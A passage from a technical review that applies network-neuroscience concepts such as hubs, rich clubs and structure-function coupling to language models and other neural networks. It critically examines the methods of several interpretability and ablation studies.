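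Studies of brain damage give the distinction some support. The review *Functional Neuroimaging in Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that damage to regions with a high participation coefficient and several systems nearby impairs many mental abilities, while damage to local hubs causes narrower problems. But the participation coefficient isn't clearly the best measure. *Cognitive impairment after focal brain lesions* (2021) compared it with a measure of how densely white-matter connections pass through a region, in groups of 402 and 102 patients. Damage to the white-matter hubs predicted general impairment better than damage to regions with a high participation coefficient.

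The usual cut-offs for classifying hubs are also a choice. *Frequency-specific network topologies in the resting human brain* classifies a hub as provincial if its participation coefficient is at most 0.30, as a connector if it is above 0.30 and up to 0.75, and as "kinless" if it is higher. The coefficient's maximum depends on the number of communities, so no hub can be kinless in a network divided into four or fewer.

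### Predicting perplexity from correlations

The most detailed claims about hubs in language models come from Zheng and colleagues, who build graphs from the correlations between hidden-state coordinates at one layer, computed over the tokens of a passage. Before looking for hubs, they tested whether these graphs could be used to predict perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the passage. They flattened each correlation matrix into a list of numbers and trained two kinds of probe (a small model that reads information from another model's internal state) on these lists, one linear and one with a hidden layer of 32 units. For comparison, they trained the same two kinds of probe on activations.

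The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained on passages it hadn't seen:

| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, hidden layer | Correlations, linear | Correlations, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Probes using correlations also predicted when an artwork was released and where a place is better than probes using activations, though by a smaller margin. For places, the best probes of Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 0.71 with correlations and 0.64 with activations.

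Removing the weakest 90% of edges hardly changed the predictions of perplexity, and $R^2$ stayed above 0.6 with only the strongest 1%. The team used thinned graphs like these for models with up to 14 billion parameters, where the best $R^2$ was over 0.91. In the three small models, the middle layers were the most informative.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's topology holds much richer information about its performance than its activations do. This can't be literally true, because they calculate the correlations from the activations. They are comparing two summaries of the activations. An activation probe that averages over the passage, as the one for artworks and places does, receives one number per coordinate, or 768 for GPT-2. The correlation matrix has 294,528 distinct entries, and even the strongest 1% amounts to 2,945 edges, almost four times as many numbers as the averages.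 Averaging also discards how each coordinate varies from token to token, which is what correlations describe. A fairer baseline would include other summaries of that variation, such as each coordinate's standard deviation.

The linear probe doesn't use the shape of the graph either, because it gives every pair of coordinates its own weight. The probe for the larger models passes messages along the edges, but it also learns a separate description of every node. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured small-worldness or modularity, so their results don't show that either property predicts performance.

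Some of the information may be about the text more than the model. In another experiment, the team trained two encoders to match graphs of the same passage from different models. The encoders scored 91 out of 100 for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, where guessing would score 50, so the graphs evidently contain a lot of information about which passage the model read. Passage length could also help a probe predict perplexity, because shorter passages give noisier correlations and models usually predict later tokens better with more context. Predicting perplexity from length and word frequencies alone would show how much is left for the graph to explain.

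The same caution applies to their test on false statements. They gave models 817 questions, each followed by a true or a false answer, and trained probes to tell the two apart. Probes trained on correlations beat the activation-based methods by up to 9.7%. The team presents this as hallucination detection, but the models were reading answers that people had written, so the test doesn't show that the probe would catch a model making something up. For over 80% of questions, graphs for two true answers or two false answers were more alike than graphs for a true and a false answer. Similar wording among the true answers could also produce that result.

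### The same hubs in every passage

To find hubs, Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B over all passages and took the 50 coordinates with the highest degree. They then checked how often each was also a hub in the graph of a single passage. Nearly 40 of them were hubs in every passage. Chance can't explain this, because the smaller model has 896 coordinates per layer, so one picked at random would make the top 50 in about 6% of passages.

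The paper calls these coordinates a default network, after the pattern of connectivity that persists in people's brains across tasks. But some stability is to be expected, because the model's weights don't change between passages. The paper also gives no formula for degree, so it is unclear what the term means here. Before thresholding, every coordinate has an edge to every other, so all degrees are equal. Counting strong edges could select different hubs from summing correlations, because positive and negative correlations cancel in a sum.

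In an ablation test, the team set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero at every token and measured the accuracy of five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU. Accuracy fell by less than 1% when the coordinates were chosen at random and by at least 20% when they were those with the highest activation. Disabling the hubs lowered accuracy the most in every model.

The paper doesn't specify whether its figures are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. The MMLU scores that Qwen's developers published for the base models suggest an answer:

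| Model | Published score | Reported drop from disabling hubs | Score left if the drop is a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.5% | 45.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.9% | 57.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6% | 61.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 66.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.7% | 69.8% | 24.1% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Disabling the hubs apparently reduced all five models to guessing. The drop grows with model size only because larger models start with higher scores, so it isn't evidence that they depend more on their hubs. A score at chance also doesn't show whether a model has lost its knowledge or can no longer produce any sensible answer. Disabling one hub at a time and measuring perplexity would be more informative.

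When LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, had to count objects in pictures, disabling hubs again did more damage than disabling the most active coordinates.

Zheng and colleagues also disabled the coordinates with the lowest degree. Removing 10% of them in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced its accuracy by 2.9%, and removing 25% reduced it by 11.7%. With 25% removed, the model still scored over 51%, compared with 30% when the team used Wanda to choose what to remove. However, Wanda is usually used to select individual weights, so it may be a weak baseline for removing whole coordinates. This experiment also lacks a comparison with removing random coordinates, which did so little damage at 1%.

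### Hubs or outlier dimensions?

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream carry values far larger than the rest. Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that zeroing these outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. This closely resembles an experiment that removes hubs from a network, although the researchers did not analyze the model as a graph.

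Correlation ignores scale, so large values don't automatically produce a high degree. But a single extreme token can. Suppose two coordinates vary independently over a passage of $T$ tokens, except at the first token, where both are $K$ standard deviations above their usual level. Their correlation over the passage is then about

$$\rho\approx\frac{K^2/T}{1+K^2/T}$$

With $K=50$ and $T=500$, that is 0.83, so one token in 500 creates a strong edge between two otherwise unrelated coordinates. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that "massive activations" often occur at the first token, in the same few coordinates whatever the text. Such coordinates would correlate strongly with one another and be hubs in every passage. Whether this explains the default network of the Qwen models is unknown, but it would be easy to test by leaving out the first token or correlating ranks instead of raw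 values.

Outliers could also explain the damage. Each layer divides the residual stream by its overall size before using it. If 5,119 coordinates have a value of 1 and one has a value of 300, zeroing the large one makes the overall size 4.3 times smaller, so every other coordinate is 4.3 times as large after the division as it would normally be. The model could fail for this reason alone, even if the large coordinate carried no information about the question.

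Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its variation and its average value, which correlations ignore. Sun and colleagues found that zeroing a handful of massive activations wrecked a model's performance, but replacing them with their average values did almost no harm. Much of the damage in the hub experiment could likewise come from removing the average value rather than the variation that made the coordinate a hub.

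The comparison with the most active coordinates answers part of this objection. In the 14B model, hubs seem to have done nearly twice as much damage as those coordinates, so degree must capture something that average activation misses. This could still be variance or rare extreme values, since the paper controls for neither, and it doesn't report how much the two sets of coordinates overlap. However, a coordinate's magnitude isn't a reliable guide to its importance. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that the few dimensions that dominate similarity measures often aren't the ones that matter most to a model's behaviour.

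A convincing test would pair each hub with a low-degree coordinate of similar variance and peak values, then replace each with its own average. If replacing the hubs still did more damage, degree would matter independently of variance and peak values. So far, the experiment shows only that Qwen models depend heavily on about 1% of their coordinates, and that these have a high degree.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for coordinates that matter mainly for particular subjects, by fixing one coordinate at a time at values between −2 and 2. Fixing coordinate 894 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and technical subjects as in social science. They found this coordinate by searching through many for a large difference, so the result needs to be confirmed on new questions.

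### Hubs in graphs of features

An edge has a clearer meaning if it comes from an ablation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) builds a graph this way for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells, with genes in place of words. The nodes are learned features, each a direction in the residual stream. Kendiukhov disabled 4,065 features at layer 5 one at a time and measured how features at layers 6, 11 and 17 responded in 20 cells. An edge connects a disabled feature to a later feature if the response was consistent and larger than half a standard deviation.

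The graph has 1,393,850 edges. The median feature affects 284 later features. The largest hub, which Kendiukhov labels as negative regulation of gene expression, affects 2,138 of a possible 13,824. Eight of the 20 largest hubs match no known biological pathway. Earlier work traced only features with a clear biological label, so it would have missed these eight.

Going by the published counts, hubs seem less dominant in the model's circuits than Kendiukhov implies by calling the circuits "hub-dominated" and comparing them to scale-free networks. The 72 features with more than 1,000 edges are 1.8% of the total and have between 6% and 7% of all edges, estimated from the counts for the top 20. That is about four times what they would have if edges were spread evenly. The largest hub has only 7.5 times as many edges as the median feature, and the paper doesn't test whether the number of edges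 per feature follows a power law, as it would in a scale-free network.

Some hubs may just be features that are active more often or more strongly, because disabling a rarely active feature changes little. The same doubt applies to the Qwen hubs, and comparing edge counts with activation levels would help to resolve it.

An earlier study of the same model shows how the choice of layers can create hubs. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, disabled 30 features at each of four layers and measured the effects on all later layers. The features with the most edges were in layer 0, and the paper describes them as "broadcast nodes". But features in layer 0 have 17 later layers to affect, while those in layer 15 have two:

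| Layer | Later layers | Average edges per feature | Average per later layer | Largest hub | Its share of possible edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 | 8,028 | 10% |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 | 4,703 | 9% |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 | 3,536 | 13% |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 307 | 3,257 | 35% |

Features in layer 15 have about twice as many edges per later layer as features in layer 0, and the largest hub in layer 15 connects to a much larger share of the features it could reach. The exact counts are uncertain because the edges at the four layers add up to about 165,000, but the paper gives a total of 52,116.

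The same study found hubs among the affected features. Some features in layer 16 responded to as many as 93 of the 120 disabled features. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that layer 16 combines many earlier computations.

Neither study tests whether the model depends on its hubs. Kendiukhov suggests that disabling about 70 of them might do unexpected damage, but the closest experiment disabled eight sets of three features chosen by biological theme. Disabling three related features together had, on average, only 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Features are evidently partly redundant, so removing several hubs might do less harm than expected from their edge counts. However, part of the shortfall may occur simply because a feature's activity can't fall below zero, no matter how many of its inputs are removed.

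### Strength and centrality in image classifiers

In smaller networks, researchers have compared the centrality of units with accuracy across populations of networks. Scabini and Bruno (2021), in *Structure and Performance of Fully Connected Neural Networks*, trained 4,000 image classifiers, 1,000 on each of four image collections. All had hidden layers of 200 and 100 units and differed only in their random starting weights, which Scabini and Bruno drew from an unusually wide range so that some networks would learn well and others badly. On handwritten digits, the best 100 networks averaged 94% accuracy and the worst 100 averaged 54%.

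They calculated eight centrality measures for every hidden unit. For pictures of clothing, the average signed strength of the units in each layer almost completely separated the best 100 networks from the worst 100. Several other measures did too, but the two based on paths through the network did not.

They then sorted the units into six types by strength, subgraph centrality and a version of clustering that works without triangles. In the best networks, about 30% of hidden units belonged to a type with slightly negative strength. The worst networks had more units with high subgraph centrality.

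Subgraph centrality counts the routes that start and end at a node, with longer routes counting for less:

$$s_i=\sum_j u_{ij}^2\,e^{\lambda_j}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix and $u_{ij}$ is node $i$'s entry in the $j$-th eigenvector. In graphs this dense, the largest eigenvalue is so far above the others that its term makes up nearly the whole sum. Raising that eigenvalue by 1 multiplies every unit's centrality by about 2.7. A high score therefore depends more on the whole network than on one unit's place in it. This would explain why the averages for the two hidden layers rose and fell together almost perfectly.

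The six types were similar for all four image collections, which Scabini and Bruno read as a universal pattern. But all the networks had the same architecture and the same range of starting weights, and the paper reports no measurements from before training, so training may not have created the six types. Many of the networks had also learned very little. On the texture images, average accuracy was 14.6%, where guessing would give 10%. The results therefore concern the differences between failed and moderately successful training, and may not apply to networks that people would use.

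Strength calculated from weights alone also ignores the signal a unit receives. A unit with large incoming weights may do nothing if the units before it are inactive. *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* adds a version of strength based on the signal that reaches each unit when the network is given training data. This corrects for inactive inputs, but rescaling a unit's weights can still raise its measured strength without changing the network's output.

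Pruned networks have hubs in a more literal sense, because their units can differ in how many connections survive. Kang, Moore and colleagues studied "lottery tickets", the sparse networks that remain after systematic pruning, in *Structural network measures reveal the emergence of heavy-tailed degree distributions*. A few units kept far more connections than most, and a few strong pathways dominated. Under heavy pruning, the network measures changed before performance collapsed, so they could serve as a warning that pruning has gone too far.

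Kang and colleagues see similar patterns in brains and call this "compelling evidence" that such features are optimal for processing information. The evidence is weaker than that, because pruning that removes the smallest weights acts as a threshold, and a threshold can turn modest differences between nodes into apparent hubs, as in the simulations of Cantwell and colleagues. The inputs can add to the effect. In pictures of digits, for example, the pixels at the edge are nearly always blank, so pruning can remove their connections without hurting performance, while the central pixels keep theirs. To show that the hubs help, one would have to train both the pruned network and another with the same number of connections spread more evenly, then compare them.

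### Do hubs form a rich club?

In brains, hubs also tend to connect to one another. Neuroscientists speak of a rich club if the connections among hubs are denser than their degrees alone would produce. As Sporns, in *Network attributes for segregation and integration in the human brain*, explains, the comparison is with a random network that preserves every node's degree. The density among nodes with more than $k$ edges is

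$$\phi(k)=\frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}(N_{>k}-1)}$$

where $N_{>k}$ is the number of such nodes and $E_{>k}$ is the number of edges between them. Dividing $\phi(k)$ by its average in the random networks gives the normalised value, which is above 1 for a rich club.

The null model matters because nodes with many edges often share one by chance. In the six-node graph of two triangles, the two nodes of degree 3 share an edge, so $\phi(2)=1$. But they also share one in 42 of the 54 possible wirings with these degrees, so the normalised value is only 1.29. A graph this small can't provide evidence of a rich club.

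Zheng and colleagues, Kendiukhov, and Scabini and Bruno don't report this test. It wouldn't work on Kendiukhov's larger graph, because all the disabled features are in layer 5 and no edge connects two of them. In a plain layered network, hubs in the same layer can't share an edge either, so the random networks would have to preserve the layers as well as the degrees.

Zheng and colleagues' coordinate graphs allow a rich-club calculation, but a positive result would be hard to interpret. Correlations tend to form triangles anyway, and an extreme first token would link all the coordinates it affects to one another. Edge swapping removes both effects from the null model, so the hubs could appear to form a rich club for purely statistical reasons.

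A rich club is also defined by degree, so it has the same problem with large communities. Bertolero et al. propose using a "diverse club" instead, made up of the nodes whose connections are spread most evenly over the communities. In the one language model where Huang and colleagues compared attention heads' importance with their bridge scores, most of the important heads had low scores, so a diverse club of heads would exclude most of them.

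## Does functional connectivity follow the weights?

Some studies identify communities and hubs in artificial networks using graphs of weights, and others use graphs of correlated activity. If strongly connected parts also tended to have correlated activity, a finding from one kind of graph would be evidence about the other. Neuroscientists call this relationship structure–function coupling.

### Wiring and activity in brains

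*Predicting human resting-state functional connectivity from structural connectivity* (Honey, Sporns and colleagues, 2009) compared diffusion and functional MRI scans of the same five people. With the cortex divided into 66 regions, the strength of the wiring between two regions correlated at 0.66 with the strength of their functional connection. Leaving out pairs with no consistent wiring raised this to 0.82. With 998 smaller regions, the two correlations were 0.36 and 0.53.

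Distance accounts for part of this, because nearby regions tend to have both more fibres between them and more similar activity. After the team removed the effect of distance from the 66-region data, a correlation of 0.47 remained.

Inferring wiring from activity is much harder. With the 998 regions, a threshold low enough to include 80% of the directly connected pairs also included more than 40% of the unconnected pairs. Unconnected pairs were about 30 times as common, so only about 6% of the pairs above the threshold had a direct connection. The share was still only 28% in a simulation where the team knew the exact wiring.

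The strength of the coupling also depends on how researchers measure functional connectivity and how they treat the wiring data. *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain* (Liu, Luppi and colleagues, 2025) tested 239 measures on scans of 326 adults, and wiring explained between 0 and 25% of the variation, depending on the measure. Measures that remove the influence of other regions, such as partial correlation, were among those most strongly coupled to the wiring. In *Uncovering the invariant structural organization of the human connectome* (2020), the correlation between wiring and functional connectivity was below 0.3 in all 196 people, but rescaling the wiring strengths raised it.

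### How one attention head can feed another

Li and colleagues made the same comparison for the attention heads of language models. A head computes a query at each position in the text and compares it with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. It then copies a weighted average of the values, giving most weight to the positions that match best. An earlier head can influence a later head's queries (what it looks for), keys (what each position is matched on) or values (what it copies). *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a pair of heads connected through values as a "virtual attention head", because the second head passes on what the first one copied.

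Two matrix products summarise each head. $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$ describes what it copies into the residual stream, and $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^\top$ describes how it matches queries with keys. For an earlier head $A$ and a later head $B$, the strengths of the three routes are

$$\begin{aligned}SC_Q&=\lVert W_{OV}^A\,W_{QK}^B\rVert\\ SC_K&=\lVert W_{OV}^A\,(W_{QK}^B)^\top\rVert\\ SC_V&=\lVert W_{OV}^A\,W_{OV}^B\rVert\end{aligned}$$

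where the bars, as before, denote the overall size (norm) of a matrix. The structural edge is the sum of the three.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who introduced these scores in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, divided each score by the norms of the two matrices and subtracted the average for random matrices. Li and colleagues do neither, so doubling a head's output weights doubles all its outgoing edges, even though its directions match those of later heads no better than before. Weight size could also explain why the largest edge in GPT-2 Small is about 100,000 times as strong as in a copy with random weights, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of learned structure. Each edge multiplies four weight matrices, so weights 18 times as large in each matrix would produce a ratio of about that size.

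The team defines the functional edge between two heads as the correlation between the sizes of their outputs, after removing the effect of the residual stream's size. Output size is a reasonable measure of activity because a head whose function doesn't apply to the input often attends to a default token with a small value vector, which keeps its output small. But output size doesn't capture direction. GPT-2 Small has some heads that promote a name as the next word and others that suppress it. If both kinds respond to the same tokens, their output sizes correlate strongly even though their effects are opposite.

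The coupling $\kappa$ is the correlation between the structural and functional edges over all pairs in which one head comes before the other:

$$\kappa=\mathrm{corr}\big(SC_{\text{total}},\,FC\big)$$

### Coupling by depth

The team calculated $\kappa$ for all pairs of heads and for the early, middle and late thirds of each model:

| Model | All pairs | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
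| GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.173 | 0.104 | 0.011 |

Over a whole model, the weights therefore explain almost none of the variation in correlated activity, at most 0.6% in Llama. The highest correlation, 0.40 in early Pythia, corresponds to only 16%.

The values for the thirds can all be positive while the overall value is near zero, because most pairs connect different thirds. In a 12-layer model, this is true of 48 of the 66 pairs of layers. The depth profile covers only the other 18, assuming both heads have to be in the same third.

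Differences between layers could also produce a positive $\kappa$ on their own. Suppose two neighbouring layers have unusually large weights and unusually similar activity. $\kappa$ would be positive even if, within those layers, the more strongly connected heads were no more correlated than the others. This resembles the effect of distance in the brain. Shuffling the heads within each layer and recalculating $\kappa$ would test for it. Li and colleagues include such a shuffle among their null models but don't report its effect on $\kappa$.

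They attribute the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia mainly to training, since both models have 12 layers of 12 heads. However, the architectures differ in how they encode position. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, while Pythia rotates its queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, and the product $W_QW_K^\top$ leaves out this rotation. With only one copy of each model, it is also unclear how much $\kappa$ would vary between training runs of the same model.

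*Group-common and individual-specific effects of structure–function coupling in human brain networks* reports that coupling in brains is higher in sensory and motor areas than in association areas, which combine information from several sources. Coupling in Llama and Pythia is strongest near the input, which might resemble the pattern in brains, but GPT-2 Small doesn't fit this pattern.

### Heads that share weights

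Llama-3.1-8B provides a test with a known answer. Its 1,024 heads form 256 groups of four, and all the heads in a group use the same key and value matrices. Before collecting any data on this model, the team predicted that heads in the same group would have similar incoming edges, stronger activity correlations and a tendency to fall into the same community. All the predictions held:

| Measure | Same group | Comparison |
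|---|---|---|
| Similarity of incoming query edges | 0.981 | 0.958 (other groups) |
| Similarity of incoming key edges | 0.997 | 0.958 (other groups) |
| Similarity of incoming value edges | 0.995 | 0.942 (other groups) |
| Size of activity correlation | 0.360 | 0.176 (other groups, same layer) |
| Community purity | 0.795 | 0.685 (heads shuffled within layers) |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that key and value edges are similar by construction. The query result is also partly by construction, because the formula for $SC_Q$ contains the shared key matrix.

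The activity result is more informative, but it doesn't show that activity follows connections. The two heads in each tested pair are in the same layer, so neither can send anything to the other. Their activity correlates because both use the same value vectors. If both attend fully to the same token, they use the same vector, and their outputs differ in size only because their output matrices differ.

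Community purity is the average share of a group's heads that are in the group's most common community. If the 32 heads in each layer were divided evenly between two communities, random groups of four would have a purity of 0.675. With five equal communities, it would be just under 0.5. The shuffled value of 0.685 therefore suggests about two communities per layer, although one large community and a few small ones could give the same figure. The purity of the real groups is about a third of the way from the shuffled value to a perfect score, which is a clear but moderate effect.

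### Recovering a known circuit

The second test uses the 26 heads that GPT-2 Small uses to identify indirect objects. Earlier researchers had sorted these heads into seven roles by intervening on the model. Li and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, found communities in the activity graph and checked whether heads with the same role were in the same community. They measured the agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the communities carry no information about the roles and 1 if they match the roles exactly.

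| | Trained model | Shuffled roles | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.37–0.41 | about 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Purity | 0.81–0.85 | about 0.66 | 0.70 |

The lower figures in each range are for activity with the size of the residual stream removed. All the results were better than those for shuffled roles at the team's significance level. A purity of 0.81 to 0.85 means that 21 or 22 of the 26 heads were in the main community for their role, compared with about 17 by chance. Several roles can share the same main community, so high purity doesn't mean that the communities separated all seven roles.

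A simpler explanation is that the communities follow depth. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repeated or previous tokens are in early layers, and the heads that move names to the output are in late ones. Splitting the model into its first six and last six layers, without measuring any activity, gives a mutual information of 0.43 and a purity of 0.96, both higher than the communities' scores.

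The model with random weights shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the result. But in a trained model, heads at similar depths may be active on similar tokens whatever their roles. The shuffle doesn't rule this out, because it mixes roles across all layers. Shuffling roles only among heads in the same half of the model would be a stricter test.

### The choice of resolution

The paper's rule for choosing communities, which keeps the division with the largest $Q(\gamma)$ for $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 2, favours the lowest $\gamma$. To see why, let $s$ be the share of edge weight inside the communities of a division $P$, and $a_c$ the share of total strength in community $c$. If $P^*$ is the best division at some $\gamma$ above 0.5, then

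$$Q_\gamma(P)=s-\gamma\sum_c a_c^2$$

$$\max_P Q_{0.5}(P)\;\ge\;Q_{0.5}(P^*)\;>\;Q_\gamma(P^*)=\max_P Q_\gamma(P)$$

The lowest $\gamma$ is therefore always selected, provided the algorithm finds the best division at each value. This produces large communities, which raise purity because heads with the same role are more likely to be together by chance. With a single community, purity is 1 and mutual information is 0.

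Judging by the published numbers, the team doesn't seem to have applied this rule as written. A single community scores $1-\gamma$, or 0.5 at the lowest setting, but the paper reports a modularity of only 0.176 for GPT-2 Small. The mutual information is also well above zero, so the published division can't be a single community. Most likely, the team compared all the divisions by plain modularity, with $\gamma=1$, which would be sound but isn't the rule in the paper. Reporting the results at every $\gamma$ would show whether the choice matters.

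### Shared input and missing routes

Two heads can have correlated activity because they read the same information, without either influencing the other. Li and colleagues treat this as the main confound in their data. They correct for the size of the residual stream, but their notation suggests that they use its size at the start of the model, before any head has written to it. If so, the correction can't remove what earlier layers add to the stream. Strong correlations within layers remain after the correction, which they attribute to shared input.

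A single number per token also can't capture everything that heads share. Suppose two heads both respond to numbers in the text, each with a correlation of 0.7, and are otherwise unrelated. Their activity then correlates at 0.49. If the size of the stream has a correlation of 0.3 with the presence of numbers, controlling for stream size lowers the correlation between the heads only to 0.47.

Partial correlation, which did well in the brain benchmark, would remove far more, though it can also create false edges. Other measures add similarity unrelated to shared input. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026), a pruning method that aims to preserve functional connectivity, uses cosine similarity. This measure doesn't subtract each unit's average, so two unrelated units, each with an average activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, would have a similarity of 0.8.

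The graph also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If head A changes what a feed-forward layer computes and head B reads the result, A influences B by a route that the structural edge doesn't measure. Indirect routes also matter in brains. Among pairs of regions with no direct connection but at least one two-step route, Honey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the strength of the two-step routes and functional connectivity. The low values of $\kappa$ may partly reflect indirect routes missing from the graph.

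### Do the scores find heads that interact?

$\kappa$ could also be low because the structural score is a poor measure of communication. The score worked well in the two-layer model of the original 2021 study, where the only substantial connections ran from one first-layer head to the keys of several second-layer heads. Those second-layer heads were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

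In larger models, the score is much noisier. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random pairs, even with the normalisation that $\kappa$ lacks.

The reason seems to be that heads communicate through very few directions. Merullo's team split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one, and scored them separately. One component of a head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. A rough calculation shows why such a component barely changes the whole-matrix score. Suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions out of 768. If the directions are random, the squared overlap is about 5.3. Aligning one pair of directions perfectly raises the total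 to only 6.2, but it raises that component's own overlap from 0.08 to 1. The team found such channels for queries and values, but not for keys.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, instead ignore the sizes of the weights and measure only how much two heads' directions overlap. They ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small by this measure and by the standard composition score, then checked whether heads with known roles appeared near the top. The standard score averaged 0.265 and their measure averaged 0.395, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would give about 0.25. The test shows whether the top pairs contain heads with known roles, not whether the two heads in a pair interact. Still, a standard score this close to chance is a good reason to recalculate $\kappa$ with better structural edges.

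### Weights and activity in other networks

In ablation tests by Hod and colleagues, neither weights nor activity was consistently better for finding clusters whose removal did unusual damage. The Fisher statistic was 2.54 for weights and 1.89 for activity in VGG-16, and 1.29 and 1.73 in the small convolutional networks. This is only weak evidence that activity follows the weights, because two methods can find equally important clusters without finding the same ones.

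Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, trained recurrent networks on 20 simple cognitive tasks and grouped units by how much their activity varied in each task. Units in the same group were closer together than in randomly shuffled networks only when training penalized long connections. This comparison tests the units' positions rather than their wiring, and positions are arbitrary in a network trained without the penalty. Comparing the weights within and between groups would test more directly whether functional connectivity follows the weights.

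*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization in recurrent* reports that activity separated before the connections did, and that each of the two groups of neurons developed strong connections to one output and weak connections to the other. But the output weights were almost bound to separate, because the penalty kept the groups' information apart and each output needed only one of the two remembered bits. Strongly modular wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions, since Béna and Goodman found clear specialisation only when modularity was near its maximum.

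### What interventions add

Li and colleagues state plainly that their structural edges measure potential communication, not communication that takes place, and that their functional edges aren't causal. Measuring effective connectivity, the actual influence of one head on another, takes an intervention. The three kinds of connectivity can differ in several ways:

| Situation | Weights from A to B | Correlation | Effect on B of changing A |
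|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B directly | Strong | High | Yes |
| A and B read the same information | Weak | High | No |
| A could drive B but is inactive on this text | Strong | Low | No |
| A drives B through a feed-forward layer | Weak | High | Yes |

The effect also depends on the state of the receiver. For nervous systems, *Bringing Anatomical Information into Neuronal Network Models* (2020) defines effective connectivity as the strength of a connection multiplied by a factor for how susceptible the target is to more input. Similarly, an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token hardly responds to a small change in its query.

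Brain researchers often have to estimate effective connectivity from a model of the activity. *Macroscale coupling between structural and effective connectivity in the mouse brain* (Benozzo, Baron and colleagues, 2024) does this, then compares the estimates with directed maps of mouse wiring. In a transformer, researchers can measure effective connectivity directly with activation patching, which inserts a head's output from one prompt into the model's run on another prompt.

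Merullo's team used interventions to test the channels they had found in the weights. When a sentence mentions John and Mary and then says that John gave a drink to someone, certain heads inhibit attention to "John" so that a later head copies "Mary". Deleting the highest-scoring component of one of these heads usually weakened the inhibition by 7 to 14%, although it had little effect for one of the four heads. The team also replaced a head's output with a vector along the channel. By changing the vector's size, they could make the later head avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were. Random heads and other components didn't have this effect. The weights correctly predicted a causal connection here, but only after the team had split the matrices and knew which heads to examine.

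Interventions can also show that a strong connection isn't specific to a task. Across 100 cases, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked the earlier heads that feed into each head of the same circuit. Starting from a head that moves names, it found an inhibition head every time, at a median rank of 4. Two heads in the first layer that detect repeated tokens ranked even higher as sources for other heads. But they ranked just as high on prompts without a repeated name, so their rank isn't evidence that the task uses them.

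Patching is also limited, because its results apply only to the chosen prompts and a model can compensate for a disabled head. GPT-2 Small has eight backup heads that can take over when the main name-moving heads are disabled, so disabling one head at a time can understate that head's usual role.

A causal graph of all the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would nevertheless be feasible. The model has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, but researchers could disable each of the 1,024 heads once and record the response of every head in later layers. This would measure total effects, including those that pass through other heads and feed-forward layers. To isolate the direct effects, researchers would need a separate patch for each pair. The total effects would be enough to test whether weights or correlations better predict which heads influence each other.
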